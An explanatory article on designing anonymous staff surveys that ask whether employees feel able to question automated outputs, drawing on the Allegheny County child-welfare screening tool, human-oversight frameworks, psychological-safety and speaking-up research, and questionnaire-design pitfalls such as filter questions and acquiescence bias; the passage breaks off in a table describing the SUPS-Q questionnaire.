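# Anonymous staff surveys on comfort with questioning automated outputs: design, response bias and what the answers reveal

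## Why organisations ask staff whether they can question automated systems

In an anonymous staff survey on comfort with questioning automated outputs, employees report whether they feel able to challenge a computer system's results. Employers use these surveys where software scores, flags or drafts something and staff have to catch its mistakes. Much of the relevant research is about speaking up at work and in hospitals generally, and a smaller part is about software.

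At the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers listen to allegations of neglect or maltreatment and decide whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, which a program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool computes from administrative data such as past welfare contacts and criminal records. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), two models estimate, for each child on the call, the probability of a later placement outside the home and the probability of another call to the hotline. The worker sees the highest resulting score. When any child's placement score reaches 18, the program labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

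Suppose the label appears on a call about something minor, and the worker who opens the family's file suspects that old history has pushed the score up. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes a worker with a similar complaint, that a prison term from ten years ago has no bearing on what is happening in the family now. A worker can follow the label without anyone's permission, but disagreeing with it means going to a supervisor and arguing against the score.

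Some of the county's scores were wrong, though usually not by much, because a software fault made database queries return zeros instead of facts about the family. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and found that workers had followed the tool less often when the displayed score misestimated the risk, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

That is good news about these workers, but it comes from records of decisions, which look the same whether a worker agreed with a score or doubted it and let it stand. The main reason to ask staff is that only they know which happened.

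### Overrides and automation bias

The hotline score is an automated output, which means any score, recommendation, flag, draft or decision that software produces, with or without AI, and that a member of staff has to use or check. If the worker closes the call against the label, that is an override, a recorded act in which a member of staff replaces or rejects an automated output in a particular case. Human oversight is the wider activity of monitoring by people who can judge a system's outputs and step in to change them. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions), calls the person who does this the operator and defines an operator as having both proper training and enough authority to override.

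The most familiar failure of oversight is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output and overlook evidence that it is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error that result. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when a worker passes over a child in danger because the score is low. In a commission error, the person follows a bad recommendation despite contrary evidence, as when a worker sends investigators to a family because the score is high, though nothing in the file justifies it. The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a system make mistakes start to ignore it even when it is right.

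A worker can question an automated score, check the file and conclude that the score was right, so an employer who asks about questioning should not be hoping for as many overrides as possible. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers an algorithm's risk score improved children's outcomes and reduced racial disparities. Allegheny County treats its own score as one input among several. Screeners and their supervisors may use it as guidance and keep discretion over the decision, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), from the county's Department of Human Services.

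### What oversight requires

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the most useful account of what an operator needs. It treats reducing risk as the purpose of oversight and sets out four things a person must have to do that reliably. The EDPS adopted all four in its September 2025 paper, in plainer words and with one substantive change.

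| Sterz and colleagues | EDPS | At the hotline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal power | Means to intervene and override | The worker can close a call despite the score, if need be with a supervisor's approval |
| Epistemic access | Access to the relevant information | The worker can read the family's file and understands roughly what the score measures |
| Self-control | Agency | The worker can decide against the score and carry the decision through |
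| Fitting intentions | Fitting intentions | The worker wants to protect children and treat families fairly, and not merely to clear the queue |

The change is in the third row. For Sterz and colleagues, self-control is largely about the operator's state of mind. Their examples of people who lack it include someone who is severely sleep-deprived and someone whose attention drifts because watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) summarises the condition as acting autonomously and retaining attention. For the EDPS, agency is more about the operator's position in the organisation, that is, whether they can in practice go against the system when that is right.

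A question about comfort is mainly about agency. It does not show whether a worker's mind wanders on the fortieth call of a shift, and it is a poor test of causal power. Sterz and colleagues distinguish "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, from options that are real but unattractive. A hotline worker who dreads going to the supervisor's office to question an output has a real option, and the survey is meant to measure how unattractive that option has become.

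Information is harder to separate from comfort. The EDPS points out that operators who face complex or specialised data may feel unqualified to challenge the output, so a worker who reports discomfort may lack knowledge rather than be afraid. A poorly informed worker may also report comfort. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) recounts an earlier study of the Allegheny tool in which call screeners had received minimal information about how it worked, considered it unreliable, and made a collaborative game of working it out. Such staff may feel free to question a score but be unable to tell when they are right to.

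*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for effective oversight, describes error detection as identifying that the system has gone wrong and then deciding whether to override it. Comfort matters mostly at the second step. If Sterz and colleagues are right that an operator must meet all four conditions, widespread discomfort is a strong sign that oversight has a problem, since agency is probably missing, but widespread comfort doesn't show whether the other three are met.

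### Fear of the consequences

Operators with the formal power to override an automated system may still leave its output alone because they fear what will happen to them if they change it, particularly if the system later proves to have been right. The EDPS calls this a lack of perceived agency. Employers often assume that operators with this power will use it, which the EDPS lists among the flawed assumptions about human oversight. It concludes that operators can exercise agency only if they do not fear implicit or explicit consequences from their employer for overriding.

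The hotline shows why a mistake made by overriding the system might feel worse than one made by following it. If a child comes to harm after a worker talks a supervisor out of an investigation the program had marked as mandatory, the worker has only personal judgement to point to, whereas a worker who followed a bad score can point to the score. This gives a cautious person a reason to go along with a doubtful output. It does not always lead people to comply, because organisations also blame operators for failing to stop a faulty system, a habit the EDPS warns against.

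This can happen without anyone making a threat. Sterz and colleagues suggest that having to file a report after each override can be enough, if operators believe they could not explain themselves well. But they also expect people who must account for their decisions to pay closer attention, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. Whether a reporting rule improves operators' judgement or discourages them from using it probably depends on what managers do with the reports.

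Targets can have a similar effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) names authority as one of five principles for designing oversight, and defines it as staff being able to override a system without harming their careers where the employer measures how many cases they get through. Sometimes managers apply pressure openly, as in Poland's public employment service, where some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

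An override log cannot show any of this, because it records only the overrides that people went ahead with. A low count could mean a good system, inattentive staff or frightened staff. The surveys promise anonymity because asking frightened staff to answer by name would put them back in the position they are trying to avoid. Researchers have not filled the gap either. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) observes that earlier work on oversight and human-AI interaction focused mostly on outcomes and less on the people involved. The EDPS wants auditors to examine whether an organisation's culture encourages challenge, and it calls for standard metrics of oversight performance. It does not prescribe a staff survey, though one would be an inexpensive way to start examining that culture.

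### The UK government's toolkit

In June 2025 the UK Cabinet Office turned similar ideas into advice for managers in its *Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit*. The Cabinet Office's Government Communications team had built Assist, a generative AI tool that helps government communicators summarise documents and write first drafts. The toolkit sets out what the team learned about risks that arise when well-meaning people use such tools in ordinary ways.

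One of its invented examples is Sarah, a hiring manager who must check an AI tool's scores for job applications before drawing up a shortlist. Each score comes with a brief rationale. They all look plausible to her, and she changes nothing because she thinks her organisation is unlikely to have supplied an unreliable tool. Nobody has intimidated her, so she might truthfully say in a survey that she feels comfortable questioning the scores, even though it has not occurred to her that there is anything to question.

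The toolkit gives three principles for making a human check effective. The reviewer needs relevant expertise (including a basic understanding of the algorithm, its data and its likely biases), enough time, and the authority to challenge outputs or the way the organisation is using the tool. The toolkit places psychological safety, the belief that one can raise a doubt, question or mistake at work without punishment or humiliation, under authority, alongside the seniority or organisational support to escalate a problem. Grouping safety with the power to act is reasonable as advice but awkward for measurement, because a junior employee may feel safe saying that an output is wrong but have no power to stop its use, while a manager with that power may be afraid to use it.

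The Cabinet Office says the team listed more than 100 hypothetical risks and cut them to 33 priorities. The team tracked the key ones with existing data, such as login rates. Where it had no data, it added new methods, including "staff survey questions about Assist usage and attitudes". The toolkit does not include a validated comfort scale (a set of questions tested to check that they measure what they should), or even a sample question on whether staff feel able to challenge an output.

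The companion guide, the Cabinet Office's *The People Factor* (2025), tells organisations to consider whether they provide the psychological safety for people to escalate concerns, but again doesn't explain how to find out. The Cabinet Office's sign-up form for Assist asked about experience with AI, confidence and AI literacy, but confidence in using a tool is different from readiness to contradict it. The published results don't measure that readiness either. According to the Cabinet Office's *Assist* record, 1,365 users completed the initial form, 334 and 278 answered the later surveys during the private and public trials respectively, and 98% of users call the tool useful.

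Assist is also easier to question than a risk score. The Cabinet Office states that it is not a decision-making tool, and a user who dislikes a draft can ask for another without having to persuade a supervisor. The team's caution about self-report does carry over. Because people often overestimate how much time a tool saves them, the team supplemented its surveys with exercises that compared task times between people using Assist and a control group. Answers about comfort need to be compared with behaviour for much the same reason.

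### A typical question

A typical survey item is "I feel comfortable questioning the system's output", answered on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". If 34 of 40 call workers at a hotline agree, their manager would like to conclude that the workers will catch a wrong score from the system.

The answer may not be true, since some of the 34 may not believe the promise of anonymity and others may like to think of themselves as independent-minded. Even if it is true, a worker who would happily contradict the score in front of any supervisor still has to notice that it is wrong. In Allegheny County, that meant suspecting, with a caller on the line, that a number on the screen did not fit the family in the file.

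## What "comfortable questioning the system" means

Two hotline workers can both truthfully say that they feel comfortable questioning the system's output and mean very different things. One may have argued with supervisors over a dozen scores, while the other has never seen a score that looked wrong and supposes that nobody would mind being asked about one.

### Six things in one answer

A worker might have any of six things in mind when answering, and all of them can lead to either answer.

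| What the worker has in mind | A reason to agree | A reason to disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Punishment | Nobody here gets into trouble over it | The last person who did it got the worst shifts |
| Formal authority | The rules let me override | Only supervisors can override |
| Own judgment | I have done this for 15 years | I started in March |
| Trust in the system | It is often wrong, so of course I question it | It is nearly always right, so why would I? |
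| Effect of speaking up | They fixed the last fault I reported | Nobody ever replies |
| Occasion | It has never come up, but I'm sure it would be fine | It has never come up, so I can't say I do |

Most of the complaints in the right-hand column would need different remedies. Fear calls for a change in how managers behave, and inexperience calls for training. A worker who rarely questions a system because it is nearly always right may need no remedy. Trust in automation is a separate attitude, which researchers measure with its own scales. Someone who trusts the software less will question it more readily, even if they are no braver.

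Staff can be comfortable questioning a system without being good at judging when it is wrong. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy Across Clinician Experience*, clinicians diagnosed ear disease from images and then saw an AI's suggestion. When the AI disagreed with their first diagnosis, professors accepted its answer 66% of the time and junior residents 80%. Professors rejected the AI's answer more often, but their final diagnosis was right in only 11 of the 26 cases where they did.

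Staff can also be afraid to follow the software. In *Community Health Nurses’ Knowledge and Perceptions of AI in Canada*, 157 of 202 nurses were concerned about their professional accountability if an AI gave a wrong recommendation, and 149 were concerned about dismissing a correct one. Many must have had both worries. These nurses are uneasy about both following the AI and questioning it, but a survey item about questioning measures only the second worry.

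### Overriding, reporting and objecting

The word "questioning" covers at least three acts. A worker can override the output in one case, report that the system is faulty, or object to the organisation using it at all. When Allegheny County's database queries were returning zeros, a worker who noticed that a score did not fit the family could deal with that one call. Reporting the problem to the people who maintained the software might have led them to correct every later score. A worker who thought the county should not score families at all would have had to take that objection to its leadership.

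People who are comfortable with one of these acts may never attempt another. Schwappach and Gehring (2014), in *Trade-offs between voice and silence*, interviewed 32 doctors and nurses in Swiss cancer units about speaking up when a colleague made a mistake or broke a safety rule. The staff generally felt comfortable doing so, particularly about medication, and felt a strong duty to stop an error from reaching the patient in front of them. But when an error happened too fast to stop, they rarely raised it afterwards, and none of them said they spoke up to protect future patients. The same could easily happen with software errors. A worker who corrects a score for one family has done what that family needs, and reporting the fault is extra work for the benefit of strangers.

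Objecting to a system's use is different again, because staff may have no one to object to. In *Partners in Practice*, a focus-group study of primary care physicians, one participant complained that "no one asks for our input before implementation". A doctor in that position might reject the software's advice every day and still have had no say in whether the practice bought it. Conversely, a union representative could campaign publicly against a risk score but follow it on every call, because they would be personally responsible for a mistake.

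Even in a single case, a person may disagree with an output without wanting to stop it. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) had 38 physicians choose drug doses for simulated patients and then showed them an AI's recommendation. They asked the physicians how far they agreed with it and, separately, whether they would stop it if a machine were about to give the dose automatically, so that they could identify cases where a doctor disagreed with the AI but did not consider the dose a threat to the patient. Junior physicians asked for a second opinion far more often than senior ones (70% against 28%), so for junior staff "questioning the output" may mostly mean asking someone else about it.

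### Psychological safety

The best-known measure of whether people feel safe to speak up at work comes from *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999), a study of an office-furniture manufacturer. Edmondson defined team psychological safety as a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk-taking, such as admitting a mistake.

Edmondson's scale has seven statements, which respondents rate on a seven-point scale from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". Three describe an unsafe team, in which people hold mistakes against each other, sometimes reject others for being different, and find it difficult to ask each other for help. The other four describe a safe team, in which members can bring up problems and tough issues, it is safe to take a risk, nobody would deliberately undermine the respondent's efforts, and colleagues value the respondent's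 skills. All seven statements are about the team, and none mentions a tool or how comfortable the respondent feels.

The questions are about the team because psychological safety is supposed to be a belief that the team shares. In an earlier study of hospital teams, Edmondson had heard one nurse say that you are never afraid to tell the nurse manager about a mistake, while a nurse on another team in the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!" If safety is a property of teams, teammates should give similar answers and different teams should give different ones. Edmondson checked this with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the variance between teams divided by the total variance. Among 427 people in 51 teams, it was 0.39 for psychological safety, compared with 0.03 for internal motivation, which is a trait of individuals.

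An employer who looks only at the overall figure can miss a problem on one shift. Suppose 34 of 40 hotline workers say they are comfortable questioning a score, and the other six all work on the same shift of eight. The overall figure is 85%, but only two of the eight people on that shift say they are comfortable.

Edmondson expected people to reveal errors when they did not fear rejection and thought the team could make good use of what they said. Psychological safety turned out to matter more than confidence in the team's abilities. It correlated at 0.80 with the team's own reports of learning behaviour, such as discussing errors and seeking feedback, and at 0.60 with ratings by outside observers. Once Edmondson controlled for safety, confidence in the team's abilities did not help predict the team's own reports, though it did help predict the observers' ratings. The data came from one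 company at one point in time, and Edmondson acknowledged that they could not conclusively separate psychological safety from related ideas, especially trust.

In *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital. Nurses who reported lower psychological safety had a stronger intention to override AI alerts, even after the researchers adjusted for alert fatigue, moral distress and workload. The study measured only intentions, at a single point in time, so it can't show what causes what. One possible explanation is that a nurse can dismiss an alert without speaking to anyone. Clej and colleagues suggest that overrides may become reflexive or covert in an unsafe climate. They describe their psychological safety scale as covering freedom to challenge algorithmic prompts, but they used Edmondson's seven statements unmodified,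 and those are about colleagues.

### Voice and silence

Researchers use "voice" to mean raising a concern and "silence" to mean holding one back. A worker who raises no concerns may have none, so low voice does not necessarily mean silence. *Reading the Wind*, a study of how leaders' negative emotions affect employees, makes this distinction.

People who speak up a lot may also be holding a lot back. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, combined earlier studies in a meta-analysis and found a correlation of only −0.15 between speaking up and holding back. True opposites would have a correlation near −1, whereas here how often people speak up accounts for about 2% of the variation in how much they withhold. A hotline worker might report every typing error on the screen but never mention that the scores seem too high for families with old criminal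 records.

Voice and silence also have different causes. Sherf and colleagues found that silence was more strongly linked to psychological safety, and voice to perceived impact (the belief that one's contribution makes a difference). The pattern held when they followed employees over six months. This can be reconciled with Edmondson's weak result for confidence in the team, because that scale measured whether people thought the team could reach its goals, and people can believe that while expecting everyone to ignore them.

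An employer who makes staff feel safer should expect fewer hidden doubts, but not necessarily many more reports, which may depend on whether anyone acts on them. *I feel I have no voice*, a study of hospital doctors in Ireland, uses the term "acquiescent" for silence that comes from futility and "quiescent" or "defensive" for silence that comes from fear. The two often occur together. Knoll, Neves and colleagues measured both among 696 employees in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate* and found that they correlated at 0.66 within teams. A question about comfort is more likely to pick up fear than futility, because someone who has given up on reporting faults may still feel comfortable about doing so.

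### Unspoken rules

People can also keep quiet without feeling either afraid or defeated. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, used interviews and surveys to study taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate. They identified five:

- Whoever created a process will take offence if others suggest changes to it.
- You need solid data or a solution before you raise a problem.
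- You should not raise problems in front of your boss's own superiors.
- You should not embarrass your boss in public, so you raise things in private first.
- Speaking up damages your career.

The rule about solid data is particularly hard to meet for anyone who has to check software. A call worker may have good reason to think a score is too high, but can hardly show where a statistical model went wrong. Knoll and colleagues measured this rule partly with a statement that, to look good when speaking up, you must be able to answer every question, which few call workers could do about a risk model.

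These rules are hard to detect by asking about comfort. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes a passage from Detert and Edmondson saying that people sometimes experience their unwillingness to speak up as "a sense of inappropriateness" and not as intense fear. A worker who never challenges a score in a meeting because they think it would be rude has no uncomfortable experience to report.

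Knoll and colleagues found that people in the same team tended to hold similar beliefs of this kind, and that these beliefs helped to explain silence even after the researchers accounted for how open staff thought their manager was. An approachable manager may not be enough to get people to speak up. The study looked at silence about work in general, so whether the same beliefs affect how people handle doubts about a computer's output depends on how far they treat software like a superior.

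### Is software easier to question than a boss?

Software ought to be easier to contradict than a person because it has no feelings to hurt. Participants in group discussions described in *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) found they could criticise an AI's contributions without the social risk of criticising a colleague's. This was easier because the designers had told the AI to be surprising, so its output often seemed slightly off. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment by Cormier and colleagues, in which people doing a tedious computer task protested more to a robot than to a human experimenter. Other research on robots' authority has had mixed results. Most nurses in *Assessing Nurses' Knowledge Regarding the Application of Artificial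 Intelligence Among Nursing Practice* said they would follow the doctor if a doctor and an AI disagreed.

Some people go further and disregard a message because it comes from a machine. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 24 groups, each with three senior members and one junior. In some groups, an AI passed on the junior's opinion. The seniors discounted these messages because they did not come from a human, which left the juniors feeling ignored. In the related *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), one participant said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

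However, nobody in these experiments had an employer who had bought the AI and expected people to use it. At work, someone chose the system and may have to defend it. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) reports interviews with people whose work an AI system assigned or directed. They said the system was presumed to be correct, which made it hard to go against. One interviewee complained that ignoring the system "breaks everything for everyone else", so a worker who questions it may also annoy colleagues.

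*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) explains that a machine's output can acquire authority through an organisation's rules, even though the machine does not hold authority as a human manager does. Allegheny County's "mandatory screen-in" label has this kind of authority. Endorsement can have a similar effect without a rule. For clinicians interviewed in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, trust in AI depended partly on whether their institution had endorsed it, so doubting the tool could also mean doubting the hospital's judgment.

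The pressure can come from colleagues as well as superiors. In *Would I regret being different?* (2025), an experiment with imagined workplace situations, going against the local norm on AI use increased regret. When the norm favoured AI, whether it came from superiors or colleagues made no significant difference.

People sometimes rely less on software when others can see them using it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) found that workers switched from their own answer to an AI's recommendation in 30.5% of cases when their reliance on it was private, and in 26.2% when it was visible to others. They became no better at choosing when to switch, and their performance fell. Workers had some reason to worry about appearances, because when they later rated each other's records, they penalised three extra uses of AI advice slightly more than one wrong answer. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental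 Image Concerns* (2025) found lower reliance and worse performance even when the audience had no power over anyone's pay or reputation. In a workplace that looks down on relying on AI, staff may be very comfortable questioning the output and do so too often.

None of these studies compared how readily employees would contradict their boss with how readily the same employees would contradict their employer's software. My reading is that software is easier to contradict when the worker can do it alone, but that this advantage shrinks once another person has to approve the override or hear the complaint. That would make overriding the easiest of the three acts in many jobs, though not at a hotline where it can mean a trip to the supervisor's office.

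### Four workers

Suppose four call workers at a hotline respond to the survey statement "I feel comfortable questioning the system's output". All four trust the promise of anonymity and answer honestly.

Joan strongly agrees that she is comfortable questioning the system, though in three years she has never thought a score was wrong. She isn't silent in the researchers' sense, because she has no doubts to withhold. Perhaps the scores she saw were all good, or she stopped checking them long ago, but her answer would be the same either way.

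Dennis disagrees that he is comfortable questioning the system. He dreads the walk to the supervisor's office and sleeps badly after an argument, but he goes every time a score looks wrong. Schwappach and Gehring describe a similar nurse, who said she would challenge even the director if it really mattered for the patient, though it would take her quite an effort. Dennis's answer counts as a problem in the survey results, and his manager does have something to fix, but he is also the person most likely to catch a bad score.

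Ruth agrees because she is thinking of her manager, whom she has known for years. She has noticed that the program keeps missing old case files, and with her manager's approval she overrides the score each time. She has never thought of writing to the software team and wouldn't know how they would react. Many of the cancer staff likewise found it harder to speak up to people they did not know well, because they could not predict the response. The choice of listener also affects the outcome. Burris et al. (2022) found that whether speaking up leads to action depends partly on what the listener is able to do. Ruth's manager can approve an override but can't repair a database, so her answer hides a fault that still affects every other worker.

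Colin would happily contradict the program in front of anyone, but his screen has no override button and his supervisor can't change a score either. He strongly agrees that he is comfortable questioning the system if he takes the statement to be about his attitude, but strongly disagrees if he takes it to be about what his job allows. His employer couldn't learn from either answer that the button is missing.

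If the employer counts Colin as agreeing, three of the four are comfortable. The exception is Dennis, who has challenged every score he thought was wrong.

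## Writing the questions

Joan, Dennis, Ruth and Colin interpreted the same statement in four different ways because it didn't specify what counted as questioning, whom they would be questioning, or when. A better questionnaire would specify these details.

The employer has to start with what it might do with the answers. A manager who is thinking of dropping the rule that a supervisor must approve overrides needs to ask about overrides and what happens when people request approval. A manager who suspects that software faults never reach the people who could repair them needs to ask about fault reports. A question can be cut if no answer to it would change what anyone does.

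### The system, the act and the period

A survey at a child-welfare hotline should call the tool whatever staff call it. "The system" is too vague, because it could mean the risk score, the case database or the whole network of courts and caseworkers. An employer with one tool can name it. EDUCAUSE's *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education Survey*, from an association for technology in universities, has to cover thousands of tools, so it gives a legal definition of AI and later a plainer one with examples such as ChatGPT and Canva.

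The act needs the same treatment. Overriding a score, reporting a fault and objecting to the tool's use each need their own question.

Staff can remember a shorter period more easily, but fewer of them will have a doubt to report. EDUCAUSE asks about the past six months, while the hospital questionnaire described below covers four weeks. Suppose each of 40 hotline workers doubts a score about twice a year, at random times. In any four weeks, about six would have a doubt to report, compared with about 16 in three months. Four weeks is probably right where staff see doubtful outputs every day, and three months where such outputs are rarer. Starting the period at an event that people remember ("since the new phones arrived") makes the boundary clearer.

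### Doubts first

The first question about behaviour should be a filter, such as "Did you doubt a score in the last three months?" Only people who answer yes are then asked what they did about it. Without the filter, someone who had no doubts looks the same as someone who had doubts but never raised them.

The nearest existing model, the Speaking Up about Patient Safety Questionnaire (SUPS-Q), has no such filter. Swiss researchers developed it for hospital staff. In *Speaking up about patient safety in psychiatric hospitals*, Schwappach and Niederhauser (2019) used it with 817 staff. Of these, 529 said they had had a specific concern about patient safety in the previous four weeks, but 572 said they had brought one up. Even allowing for missing answers, at least 42 people reported raising a concern in that period while also reporting that they had none. They may have raised older concerns,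 passed on a colleague's, or read the questions loosely.

The filter also changes the percentages. In the psychiatric hospitals, 25% of staff had kept a concern to themselves at least once. *Speaking up or remaining silent about patient safety concerns in rehabilitation* (Niederhauser and Schwappach, 2022) used the same questionnaire in rehabilitation clinics and found 41%. But rehabilitation staff also had concerns more often. If everyone who held back a concern also reported having one, the shares among staff with concerns were 39% and 49%, which narrows the gap from 16 percentage points to 10.

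When each "yes" to a filter question leads to more questions, people may learn to say "no" to avoid them. Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014) tested this in a telephone survey by comparing answers with administrative records. People answered more accurately when all the filter questions came before any follow-ups, though the underreporting did not always occur. The grouped format may be harder for respondents, according to *A Qualitative Study on the Effects of Grouped versus Interleafed Filter Questions*, which tested it on part of a US consumer spending survey. A short staff survey with one filter gives people little chance to learn to avoid follow-ups, but staff who take it every year might. One remedy is to give people who answer "no" a few questions of their own.

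The filter question should be about doubts rather than errors. A worker on a call rarely knows that a score is wrong, so a question about "errors you noticed" would leave out everyone who suspected a problem but didn't pursue it.

### What people did last time

Three questions follow the filter, asking what the person did, what held them back from doing more, and what happened afterwards. All three are easiest to ask about the person's most recent doubt. People can recall one event better than they can summarise ten, and if everyone describes their latest doubt, the answers give a sample of how staff handle doubts. The sample is only rough, because someone with one doubt counts as much as someone with 20.

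Questions about recent events are usually more informative than questions about general feelings. Workers may interpret "comfortable" differently, so one worker's "agree" may be another's "strongly agree", but the number of times each worker overrode an output is easier to compare. Feelings are also a poor guide to how often people speak up. In *Adaptation and validation of a Korean version of the speaking up about patient safety questionnaire*, Ahn and Kim (2024) found that nurses' ratings of psychological safety correlated at only 0.12 with how often they said they had spoken up. The correlation with holding back was stronger, at −0.31, which fits the earlier finding by Sherf and colleagues that psychological safety matters more for silence than for voice.

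Counts can mislead too, because they depend on how much there is to doubt. In the rehabilitation clinics, staff who often cared for acutely ill patients spoke up more than their colleagues, but they also had more concerns and held back more of them. An employer who ranked teams by how often they challenged scores might only be identifying the team with the worst scores. A better measure is the share of their doubts that people raised.

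Memory distorts counts in at least two ways. Niederhauser and Schwappach warn that a single memorable incident may lead people to report a higher frequency. At a hotline, undercounting is also likely. A worker who briefly doubted a score and then accepted it may have forgotten by lunchtime, but will remember an argument with a supervisor for months. If people forget the doubts they dropped more easily than the ones they raised, the survey will make staff look more outspoken than they are.

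### Faulty questions

All the drafts in this table are the kind of thing a busy manager might write.

| Draft | What goes wrong | Better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I feel comfortable overriding scores and reporting faults | It is double-barrelled: Ruth overrides scores but never reports faults, so she has no true answer | Two questions |
| As we value openness, how free do you feel to challenge a score? | It is leading: staff can tell which answer the employer wants | How easy or difficult is it to tell your supervisor that a score looks wrong? |
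| Would you challenge a score that you knew was wrong? | It is hypothetical, and assumes the worker has already noticed the mistake | The last time you doubted a score, what did you do? |
| How did your supervisor react when you challenged a score? | Someone who never challenged one has to skip it or invent something | Add "I have never had reason to" and "I had reason to, but didn't" |
| Ten statements, all favourable | Anyone who agrees with everything looks comfortable | Questions whose answers are not "agree" and "disagree" |

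Even professionals sometimes miss double-barrelled questions. One item in the trust scale used in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) combines the claim that the system is "very reliable" with the claim that the respondent can count on it "to be correct all the time". A hotline worker who thinks the score is usually right would agree with the first claim and reject the second. EDUCAUSE's list of AI risks has one tick-box for a lack of leadership and professional development, so nobody can tell which of the two a respondent is missing.

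The EDUCAUSE survey is much better at handling people with nothing to report. Those who have not used AI at work can say that they didn't need to, didn't want to, or weren't allowed to. A survey about questioning outputs can offer an equivalent option, "I have never had reason to", so that Joan doesn't report a comfort she has never tested.

### Agreeing with anything

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes one explanation, which is that people automatically accept a statement as they take it in, and tired or uninterested respondents don't make the extra effort needed to reconsider it.

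Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, measured the effect in six surveys in the United States and China. For each of 53 questions, they randomly gave people either the original statement or its opposite. For example, some people saw the claim that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, and others saw the claim that he had not. Without acquiescence, the share accepting the first claim should equal the share rejecting the second. The shares differed on most questions, and the original wording sometimes overstated a belief by 40 or 50 percentage points.

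Those respondents were answering questions about politics, often on matters they knew little about. Employees know their own jobs, so the effect is probably smaller in a staff survey. But people acquiesce partly because they don't know how to answer, and an employee who has never doubted a score won't know how to answer a question about challenging one.

Hill and Roberts correct for the bias by using both versions and assuming that acquiescence distorts them equally in opposite directions. Suppose 20 hotline workers see "I find it easy to tell my supervisor that a score looks wrong", and 17 of them (85%) agree. Another 20 see "I do not find it easy", and 13 of them (65%) disagree. The corrected estimate is the midpoint, 75%, and the bias is ten points. In groups this small, a difference of four people could easily be chance, so the method suits large employers.

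The alternative is to drop "agree" and "disagree" and offer answers that fit the question, such as "very easy" to "very difficult". Dykema, Schaeffer and colleagues (2022) reviewed the research in *Towards a Reconsideration of the Use of Agree-Disagree Questions in Measuring Subjective Evaluations* and recommended this for most purposes, though some results were mixed. *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015) is more sceptical and argues that there is little evidence the change improves data quality. Part of the problem is that studies often compare the two formats unfairly. Ipsos (2022) notes that agree-disagree scales usually run between two opposites, while the alternatives usually run from none to a lot, so a study that compares them changes both the wording of the answers and the type of scale.

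The evidence is inconclusive, but an employer writing new questions loses nothing by using answer options that fit each question. If an employer already has five years of answers to an agree-disagree question, the old and new results would not be comparable after a switch.

Another common remedy is to mix favourable and unfavourable statements. The trust scale in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* has three items reworded for this reason, including "I do not like using the system for decision making". Someone who likes the system has to disagree that they do not like it, which is easy to get wrong when tired. Reversing a statement without "not" is clearer, as in "It is difficult to speak up".

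The order of the answers also matters. MeasuringU's *Survey Respondents Prefer the Left Side of a Rating Scale* reports that putting "agree" on the left slightly increases agreement, though the difference is only likely to show with more than 100 people in each group. Order effects seem to persist even when respondents have money at stake. *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two Trillion Dollar Market* finds them in the questionnaires that automated investment services use to help decide how to invest customers' savings. For a small employer, keeping the order the same every year is enough. With long lists of reasons, however, survey software can shuffle the order for each person so that the first reason doesn't get extra ticks.

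### The SUPS-Q

The SUPS-Q is closer to what an employer needs here than the better-known US hospital safety culture survey, because it is entirely about speaking up. It is also short, with four parts.

| Part | What staff report | Form of answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour | How often they had concerns (3 items), withheld them (4) and spoke up (4) | Five bands, from never to more than ten times in four weeks |
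| Barriers | What stops them from speaking up | Yes or no to each of six reasons |
| Climate | Psychological safety (5 items), encouragement (3) and resignation (3) | Seven points, from strongly disagree to strongly agree |
| Vignette | What they would do in an invented situation | Four ratings on seven points |

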